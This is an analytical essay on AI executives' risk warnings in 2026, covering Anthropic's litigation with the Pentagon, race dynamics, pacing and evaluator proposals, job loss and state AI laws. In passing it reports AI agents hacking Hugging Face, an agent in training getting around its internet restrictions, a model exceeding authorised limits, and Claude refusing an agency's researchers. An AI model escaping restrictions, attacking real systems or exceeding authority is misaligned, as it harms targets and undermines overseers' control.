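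Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company in August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) covers Trump's order to all federal agencies and a ban on defense contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military. Lin called the government's record of its reasons "slim". She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to Gellis and Masnick (2026) in *supply chain risk*, a blog highly critical of Hegseth. She wrote that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

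On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority found it reasonable to fear that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude might stop the model from doing work the military considered necessary. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, said that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

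The two rulings are compatible because they concern different laws. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the law in the California case requires a bad motive, which Anthropic did not have. The appeals court decided that the other law does not require one.

Steptoe also describes evidence that appears to conflict with Amodei's February statement that Anthropic "never raised objections to particular military operations". The government presented evidence that the company had said a potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use, and that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Steptoe does not identify the operation, so it is unclear whether Anthropic tried to stop it or only answered a question about its terms. Either way, Amodei's denial was probably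 too broad.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

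### What the refusal cost

Anthropic lost an important customer and spent most of the year in court, but the financial damage was limited. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote on March 5 that the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation did not affect the vast majority of customers, because it covered only the use of Claude in work under the department's contracts. The appeals court also called the harm "relatively contained" when it refused to suspend the designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Anthropic's revenue grew by tens of billions of dollars that year.

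It is less clear whether the government acted against Anthropic because the company had warned about it or because it had refused a contract term. Amodei had ranked democracies second among dangerous actors a month earlier, but the orders came only after his refusal, which suggests the refusal mattered more. Lin, however, found that the government was punishing the company for its criticism, but the majority in Washington rejected Anthropic's claim that the designation violated its right to free speech.

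Anthropic's warnings gave its opponents an argument and made it easier for the government to treat the company as a danger. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that in November a Trump-aligned think tank urged the full court not to rehear the case, citing the company's own statements about the threats that frontier AI poses to the world.

Musk's position is very different. On September 30 Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a Pentagon advisory project on future military technology, with Musk as one of its leaders, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The role gives Musk something to lose if he criticizes the government's use of AI, though it does not prove that he avoids doing so.

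### Whether executives place the danger elsewhere

Critics could say that company leaders blame everyone but themselves, and much of the evidence fits. Leaders usually blame terrorists when they warn about bioweapons and less responsible companies when they warn about rivals. Few name the governments that buy their products as a danger.

Amodei's refusal to supply autonomous weapons is a strong counterexample. He told a paying customer that frontier AI systems, including his own, were "simply not reliable enough", and lost the customer. He has also written about Claude's misbehavior in experiments and Anthropic's own security incidents.

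Zuckerberg has admitted that even he should not decide alone on superintelligence. Few chief executives include themselves in such a warning, but his admission has not changed who has the final say at Meta.

It is much easier for executives to call "AI companies" a risk than to name their own conduct as one. Every executive can agree with the general statement while thinking of somebody else, so nothing has to change. Altman's warning about people who trust only themselves is similarly general, and could apply to Amodei, Musk or Altman himself.

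When a company admits something about its conduct, it states what it did, when, and what it will do differently, so others can check the account and hold the company to it. Amodei came close to this in January when he suggested that AI companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to manipulate public opinion through their products. But he said only that such promises might be valuable, and he did not make them on Anthropic's behalf in that passage.

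Blaming the model falls between blaming outsiders and blaming the company. OpenAI attributed its agents' posts to misalignment, admitting a fault in its product. Anthropic attributed its break-ins to misconfiguration, more directly admitting human error. Neither explanation covers the earlier decision to run hacking tests with models that could reach real targets if the isolation failed.

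## Competition between AI companies as a source of risk

No single company is to blame for the race between AI companies. Even if every company dislikes a danger, each can still add to it, because a company that spends more on safety than its rivals bears the cost alone.

### A worked example with two companies

Amodei says bioweapon classifiers cost Anthropic close to 5% of what it spends on serving some models, and no law requires competitors to run them.

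Suppose two companies each spend $100 million a year on serving their models, including $5 million on classifiers, and each makes a profit of $20 million. (The figures in this example are invented, except for the classifiers' 5% share of serving costs.) A company that drops its classifiers saves $5 million, and it also cuts its prices and takes business worth $4 million in profit from the other. But it makes a biological attack more likely, and an attack would lead to lawsuits and harsh laws for both companies. Suppose each company without classifiers adds a one-in-1,000 chance that both companies lose $7 billion each, an expected loss of $7 million per company. The table shows annual profits in millions of dollars.

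| | B keeps its classifiers | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its classifiers** | A 20, B 20 | A 9, B 22 |
| **A drops them** | A 22, B 9 | A 11, B 11 |

Whatever B does, A earns $2 million more by dropping its classifiers, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop them, and each earns $11 million instead of $20 million. The table also omits harm to the public. If the attack would kill a million people, each company's decision to drop its classifiers adds 1,000 expected deaths.

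Small changes in the companies' incentives would reverse the outcome. A $3 million fine for running without classifiers would make it more profitable to keep them. Customers who avoid careless suppliers would have the same effect, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's safety work helped it win large companies as customers by making its models more reliable and controllable. If fear led each company to put the expected loss at $10 million instead of $7 million, neither would gain by dropping its classifiers.

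A more formal model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, also gives fear a large role. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the model describes a race between two players in terms of the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. In one outcome, both players would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses while the player behind sprints to catch up. The player behind stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it gets fewer chips. This counts against Amodei's reliance on chip export controls to make a slowdown safe.

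Real companies also make this choice repeatedly, unlike the two in the table. Each could keep its classifiers for as long as the other did, provided it could check that the other still had them.

### Racing before the summer of 2026

Of the company leaders, Hassabis most clearly treated the race itself as a danger, and from early 2025 he called for international rules. Musk and Altman treated competition as a reason that holding back would achieve little. Zuckerberg's 2025 statement on superintelligence did not mention the race, and neither did Meta's or Alphabet's filings.

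In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, a February 2025 ChinaTalk interview about his essay on export controls, Amodei presented competition as a reason for the United States to stay ahead. He called the arrival of the Chinese developer DeepSeek at the frontier "a matter of concern". But in January 2026 he wrote that AI was so valuable that restraint was nearly impossible, which he called "the trap". Quartz remarked that Amodei was in this trap himself and was collecting revenue from it.

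Leaders who want rules have to ask for ones that would also bind their own companies, while those who think the race between AI companies is unstoppable can carry on as before.

On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

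### The employees' letter

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By August 2 it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed.

The signers wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for a deliberate slowdown, because those tools do not exist, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

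John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. This helps a company that would hold back if it were sure its rivals wanted to, but each company in the example would still gain $2 million by cheating.

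OpenAI supported the letter, and Altman said the company had helped shape its wording. But OpenAI's statement, which thezvi reproduces, put the need for pacing "at some point in the future". After the attack, Altman said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that companies might have to slow down so that society could "harden" against new capabilities.

### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei went further and wrote that companies must slow down now. Amodei does not want them to stop training models. By "pacing" he means that they take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

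1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts work inside each company with access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors already work this way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
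3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express describes four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

The first step doesn't slow any company down, but it would let each of the two companies in the example see whether the other had kept its classifiers. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its rivals.

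The second step, a joint slowdown, could violate US competition law. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, so Amodei asked for a waiver.

The third step is the hardest to verify. Amodei proposed limiting how fast AI can improve itself, modeled on the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a datacenter where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

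### How the other leaders replied

Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. On September 13 he added that companies did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. If companies can do much of the work without a new law, competition constrains them less than Amodei suggests.

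Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* reports that Hassabis said Amodei's essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though details remained to be settled, and connected it to the standards body he had proposed in July. Musk replied only "Dario is right". He had a business reason to be friendly, because Anthropic rents datacenter capacity from him, according to International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Only Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown, pointing to Meta's delay of its Muse model.

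The governments whose help Amodei needed were less welcoming. Within three days, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* that China Daily, a state newspaper, described the three American companies' agreement as an attempt to "blunt China's AI advance".

### Promises and conduct

Anthropic had already given way to competition in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning matches the table above, in which a company that holds back alone loses ground and the danger remains.

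The delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic announced in November is evidence to the contrary. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. But the company is not obliged to repeat these voluntary measures, which Amodei presented as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

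OpenAI's pauses followed its own failures. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped some training for about two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, The Indian Express reports. In late September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, the company announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within authorized limits in internal tests. These decisions show that OpenAI will stop when something goes wrong, but they are weaker evidence that it would slow down as a precaution.

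| Company | Leader's position in September | Company's conduct in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed the three steps | Dropped its pause pledge, admitted evaluators, delayed its next model |
| OpenAI | Agreed and promised evaluators | Paused training after incidents, shelved a release |
| Google DeepMind | Supported the direction | Released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18 |
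| Meta | Rejected an industry-wide slowdown | Delayed Muse by several months |
| xAI | "Dario is right" | Signed the White House accord |

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, all five companies signed that accord on September 29, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic has gone furthest, giving six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from narrow redactions of information such as customer data.

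Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. In December, thezvi wrote that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

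Critics also question the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine also says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion to evaluate it, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that invests alongside the company it examines still has a reason to please it, and Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

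### Is the race forced on the companies?

Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable," including the AI race, because laws and markets shape what companies build. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race. It was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. On this view, leaders describe competitive pressure as external, but they create it every time they raise money to build a stronger model.

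One argument against pausing alone is that it lets less careful rivals take the lead. Commercial rivals have a poor record of restraint. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the scientists who agreed on safety rules for DNA research at Asilomar in 1975 with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Google's autumn releases, which came while Anthropic was slowing down, are weaker evidence for the argument, because Google had never promised to pause and a release shows little about how fast it was training its next models.

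Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In December thezvi answered that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one toward safety and one toward superintelligence. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators suggests that the race toward safety is real, but admitting evaluators is much easier for a company than delaying a model.

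The best test would be how a company behaves when it has a long lead. If competition is what stops companies from slowing down, a company that outside tests place well ahead should slow the most, because it has the least to lose by doing so. If it keeps up its pace, Karpf's explanation is better. Amodei claims that leads rarely exceed a few months, so a company could always say that its lead is too short. For the test to work, Anthropic would have to state in advance how large a "significant" lead is and let someone else measure it.

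Anthropic's delay offers a second test, but the effect on its business will not show before 2027, because a later start on training affects customers only when the finished model comes out. Researchers could then compare Anthropic's share of business customers, and the gap between its best model and its rivals', with what they were before the delay. A lasting loss would support the reply to Karpf. If Anthropic lost little, or if OpenAI and Google delayed models of their own without an accident to prompt them, restraint would look less harmful to a company than the leaders have claimed.

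## Mass job loss: foregrounded by some leaders, minimized by others

Competition also pushes companies that buy AI to replace workers. If one law firm replaces its junior staff with software, its rivals have to do the same or charge more than it does. Amodei has warned about the resulting job loss more loudly than any other leader, although economic disruption is only fourth among his five risks. Altman, Hassabis and Musk also expect AI to take over a lot of work, but they are less alarmed by it.

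### Amodei's forecast and its revisions

Amodei said in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published on May 28, 2025, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. He was referring to jobs in technology, finance, law and consulting, and he accused companies and the government of "sugar-coating" what was coming. He thought it quite possible that researchers would cure cancer and the economy would grow by 10% a year while a fifth of people had no job.

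He repeated the warning in a television interview with Anderson Cooper that November. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, he singled out tasks such as summarizing documents and preparing financial reports. Junior employees do much of this work, and they learn their profession by doing it. Companies that stop hiring them may later run short of experienced people.

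In January 2026 Amodei complained that some critics had missed the time range he gave and thought he was describing the present. He agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet. By May he sounded more hopeful. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei, on stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said that if AI does 90% of a job, people do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. But a month later Amodei wrote that there was "a decent possibility" of significant, lasting job loss whatever anyone did to prevent it.

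The forecast has become harder to test as he has restated it. Five years from the first interview is May 2030, but in January he again gave a range of one to five years without saying when it began. The wording also became looser. Axios wrote that AI could "wipe out" the jobs, while in January he wrote of jobs being "disrupted", which could include jobs that continue but involve different work.

### Why the usual adjustment might fail

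Amodei's hopeful remark in May relied on the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist, noticed that when steam engines came to need less coal, total coal consumption rose, because people found so many new uses for cheap power. The same can happen to labor. If AI does 90% of the work on each legal case and lower prices bring in ten times as many cases, lawyers are as busy as before. If lower prices bring in only three times as many, lawyers' total hours fall by 70%. If AI does 99% of the work, lawyers need 100 times as many cases to stay as busy.

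In January Amodei wrote that he would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the course of earlier automation, when people moved to other jobs after machines took over nearly all of theirs. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and their descendants went into factories and then offices. Amodei argued that AI is improving faster than people can retrain and affects many similar jobs at once. Someone who cannot find entry-level work in finance would normally try consulting or law, but AI is learning to do all three. He also expects AI to be good at most of the new jobs that replace the old ones. He fears that people with lower cognitive ability will be hit first and could form an "underclass" that retraining cannot help.

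Economists often respond to warnings of mass job loss with the idea of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, its time is limited, so it is still worth leaving people the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest. Amodei answers that this stops working if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, since even the small cost of dealing with a person might exceed what that person adds. He also concedes that wages could be very low even if everyone had something to offer.

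Amodei's point about the breadth of AI's abilities matters more than his point about speed. A fast change would make the transition painful, but he says workers could still recover from it. They could not recover if AI did the new jobs too. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, has doubts about how broad AI's abilities are. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 essay in which he called them "stubbornly jagged". He found no occupation in the US Labor Department's database in which Claude handles every task. Amodei expects such gaps to close, because developers train the next model on whatever the last one did badly. So the two disagree mainly about how long the gaps will last.

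### How the other leaders talk about work

Jensen Huang of Nvidia comes closest to denying the danger. In June 2025, two weeks after the Axios interview, he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. He has also said that chief executives who fear AI will cause major layoffs are lazy and irresponsible, according to Down To Earth's *The AI sword is falling on young job seekers*. Huang's and Amodei's views overlap somewhat. In May 2026 Amodei said companies could use AI either to do the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or to do more with the same resources, which "requires creativity".

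In January 2025 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and other companies would probably have AI that year that could program like a mid-level engineer, and that this would eventually reduce the need for human programmers. Shortly afterward Meta announced plans to cut 5% of its workforce, Axios reports. But in his August 2026 essay he expected AI to create jobs over time. Down To Earth objects that he has not said how.

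Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he told the Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that he regards the loss as temporary. In a September 2024 essay, he wrote that a lamplighter who could see today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. That is true, but the example doesn't show how lamplighters fared when electric lighting came in.

Hassabis is less certain. The better jobs he predicted to Perrigo in 2025 were a forecast only for the years before AGI.

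Musk welcomes the change. In November 2025 he told a US-Saudi investment forum that work would become optional within 10 to 20 years, something people do for pleasure, like sport. He expects everyone to receive a "universal high income". His forecast implies a much greater loss of work than Amodei's, which covered entry-level office jobs and unemployment of at most 20%.

### When lost work becomes a catastrophe

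Amodei and Musk therefore disagree less about how much work AI will do than about what happens to people who no longer need to work. Amodei's main fear, which he raised with Axios in 2025 and again in his January essay, is that citizens whose work nobody needs will lose their influence over the government. People who live on a government payment, however generous, cannot go on strike if the government cuts it.

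Wealth would also become concentrated. In January Amodei imagined AI companies and their suppliers earning about $3 trillion a year, with personal fortunes "well into the trillions". He also thought public anger or even civil unrest could make AI's other dangers harder to address. He seems to have worried about unrest for years. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Reportedly Floated Immersive Video Games*, which cites The Wall Street Journal, he suggested while working at OpenAI that immersive video games might help prevent upheaval among people who had lost their jobs to AI. He made the suggestion in an internal discussion, not as a policy proposal.

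Leaders who see job loss as an ordinary economic change point to history. Dimon told the audience in May that capitalist societies are "very good at recreating jobs", though he granted that this doesn't help a town that loses its factory. Lichtenberg makes a similar point about law firms, where cheaper legal services could make partners richer while first-year associates lose the document review work they used to be hired for. History supports the optimists about total employment but offers much less reassurance about individual workers. If Amodei is right about AI's breadth, history may be a poor guide to total employment as well.

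### What has happened to jobs so far

The best-known evidence comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) uses payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for American employers, to compare occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. In the most exposed occupations, employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 but not among older workers. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, puts employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

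This doesn't mean that 19% of those workers lost their jobs. If two occupations each employ 1,000 young people, and the exposed one shrinks to 891 while the other grows to 1,100, the exposed one ends up 19% behind after losing only about 11% of its jobs. Employers can also produce such a gap without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer beginners.

Remote work could also explain the gap. Most jobs exposed to AI are done at a computer, and many can be done from home. Companies may hire fewer beginners for these jobs because it is harder to train people at a distance, which would produce a similar gap even without AI. In the 2025 paper, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reported that the pattern remained when they left out occupations suited to remote work. This weakens the remote-work explanation, but companies changed their working habits and adopted AI during the same few years, so the two effects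 are hard to separate.

McCrory found no sign of a wider crisis. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude had not seen unemployment rise faster than other workers had. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, though he agreed that companies were hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI.

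His comparison misses newcomers to the job market, the group at greatest risk. US statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had one doesn't count as an unemployed programmer or analyst. A comparison between occupations can therefore show no problem while newcomers struggle. According to IBTimes UK, the 2026 *Employment Outlook* from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, describes the evidence linking generative AI to young people's difficulties as mixed.

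Layoffs are also a poor guide to whether AI is replacing workers. Technology companies cut more than 200,000 jobs in 2026, according to a count IBTimes UK cites from CNET, but they were also moving money into AI. A company may lay off staff to pay for datacenters without having software that can do their work.

So far the evidence fits a slowdown in hiring beginners, but not mass unemployment. One year after Amodei's first interview, unemployment was nowhere near 10%, which counts against the early end of his range. It doesn't refute his prediction, because his five years have not passed.

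### What a forecast is worth to a company

Investors can also use forecasts that AI will replace workers to estimate how much AI might earn. Alex Brunicki of the investment firm Backed VC told Fortune (2026) that if Claude does a job from start to finish, Claude's market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". Anthropic's share prospectus uses a similar measure, valuing the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion a year, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, which at an annual rate is less than a thousandth of that value.

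The prospectus, however, describes the near-term opportunity as making these workers "meaningfully more productive", not as replacing them. Anthropic has to sell to employers whose staff may resist a product that threatens their jobs, so reassurance is useful too. It also helps Nvidia, which sells more chips if companies and voters welcome AI, and Meta, which wants billions of people to use its agents.

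Down To Earth calls it "obvious" that executives softened their forecasts because they were about to sell shares. Lichtenberg suggests more cautiously that Amodei changed his tone in May either because he had changed his mind or because he found gloomy talk too damaging while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. Later events weaken both versions of the commercial explanation. Amodei returned to his warning in June, with the share sale still ahead, and in October the prospectus included a warning to investors to expect disruption "greater in magnitude" than with earlier technologies, Hindustan Times reports.

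Commercial interest can explain almost any message about jobs, since companies impress investors by warning of mass job loss and reassure customers by playing it down. It is more useful to look at what a leader proposes to do about job loss and who would pay for it.

### Proposals to cushion the loss

Amodei says he warns about jobs so that governments and companies have time to prepare. He told Axios that workers would be "a little bit better off" if the warning got through. If people prepare well and the losses never come, he can claim that the warning worked and critics can claim that he was wrong, so the warning is harder to judge than his concrete proposals.

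In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) matches its proposals to the unemployment rate:

- **About 5%.** The government would give people investment accounts, which could include shares in AI companies. It would also offer wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job, and tax credits for companies that keep workers and move them to new roles.
- **About 10%.** Unemployment benefits would last longer automatically, and people who had used them up could receive monthly payments for basic needs. Anthropic would also support rules that slow the pace at which companies replace workers.
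- **Above historical peaks.** The government would need long-term income support and new taxes to pay for it.

Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in wage insurance and in credits for keeping workers. American research suggests that wage insurance pays for itself, because people return to work sooner and pay more tax, but Canadian and German studies were less encouraging. Credits for keeping workers can preserve jobs in a crisis, but they can also prop up unproductive companies and attract fraud. Anthropic's collection of policy ideas also includes an argument by Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center for changing how the tax system treats training. Sharfuddin points out that American companies can deduct the cost of an AI system immediately but face many restrictions when they deduct the cost of training people.

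Rules that slow the replacement of workers would affect AI companies directly by limiting how quickly their customers could use AI to cut staff. Anthropic wants such rules to bind every company.

Anthropic has also committed $350 million of its own, with $200 million for research on these policies and $150 million for a fellowship program for people early in their careers. That is modest beside the "token tax" Amodei suggested in 2025, which would take perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn each time someone uses a model. On Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 alone, the tax would have come to about $490 million. Axios wrote that it could eventually raise trillions of dollars. At the $3 trillion in yearly revenue that Amodei imagined in January, it would raise $90 billion a year and take about 11 years to reach $1 trillion.

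The 2026 framework lists a levy on AI use as one of several possible taxes for the worst case, and Anthropic writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate" any of them. American unemployment peaked at about 25% in 1933. If Anthropic means that peak, even the 20% in Amodei's forecast would not trigger the tax.

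## Whether the warnings match what companies ask of governments

Amodei warns loudly about job loss, but Anthropic says it is not ready to ask for the taxes that might cover the cost. The leaders' other warnings can also be compared with the rules their companies publicly request, support or oppose.

### Interest and belief

Commercial interest may explain which dangers leaders emphasize. If so, we would expect them to stress dangers whose remedies burden their rivals, and to change their emphasis when their company's market position changes. Alternatively, leaders may mostly say what they believe. In that case, we would expect their emphasis to predate their companies, stay much the same across audiences and sometimes cost them money.

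A company can sincerely fear a danger and still ask for the version of a rule that suits it. The details of each request therefore matter, especially which companies the rule would cover, who would do the testing and who could stop a model.

### State laws, from California to Illinois

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, while Musk supported it. Amodei wrote two public letters about the bill and later said he had mixed feelings. He feared that a rigid list of requirements would miss the most important dangers and waste effort on trivial ones, which he says had happened with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

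A year later California passed a lighter law, SB 53. Companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Anthropic supported it and OpenAI lobbied against it, warning Newsom about the burden on small companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." In August 2026, a month after disclosing that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout.

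Anthropic and OpenAI both say they supported New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which resemble SB 53. Only the Illinois law requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But in April the two companies had backed opposing Illinois bills on liability for catastrophes caused by AI, as Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*.

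Anthropic supported the AI provisions of a Massachusetts proposal, and OpenAI and Google opposed them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which relays a report of September 3. On September 9, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company had supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can support one part of a bill and oppose the rest.

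### Anthropic's June proposal

Alongside Amodei's June essay, which asked for rules modeled on aviation safety, Anthropic (2026) published the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*.

The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish the results and, at least every six months, a report on the overall risk.

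An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company would then check that report. The evaluator would see the unredacted version, use the company's most capable models, question its staff and publish an assessment. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

A government agency could step in if it found any of these violations:

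- The company had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or not independent.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from models in use, even with safeguards.

The agency could fine the company, forbid it to release further models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic suggests several ways to prevent abuse of this power. For instance, the agency might have to sue instead of acting directly, or might be barred from relying on its own judgment of the risk.

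Anthropic's proposal is looser than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, but an AI company could release a model between two evaluations, and the agency would react afterward. Anthropic also leaves the choice of enforcement powers to policymakers and accepts that they might start with a lighter version. Still, it asked for a power that the government could use against Anthropic's own products.

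### OpenAI's version

Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), a plan that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, to evaluate the most capable ones before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and that a company could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore be weaker when CAISI had more work than it could finish on time.

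OpenAI also wants Congress to turn the state laws into a national one and then override state rules on the same dangers. It calls this "reverse federalism". Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws years before CAISI has working tests for loss of control or self-improvement.

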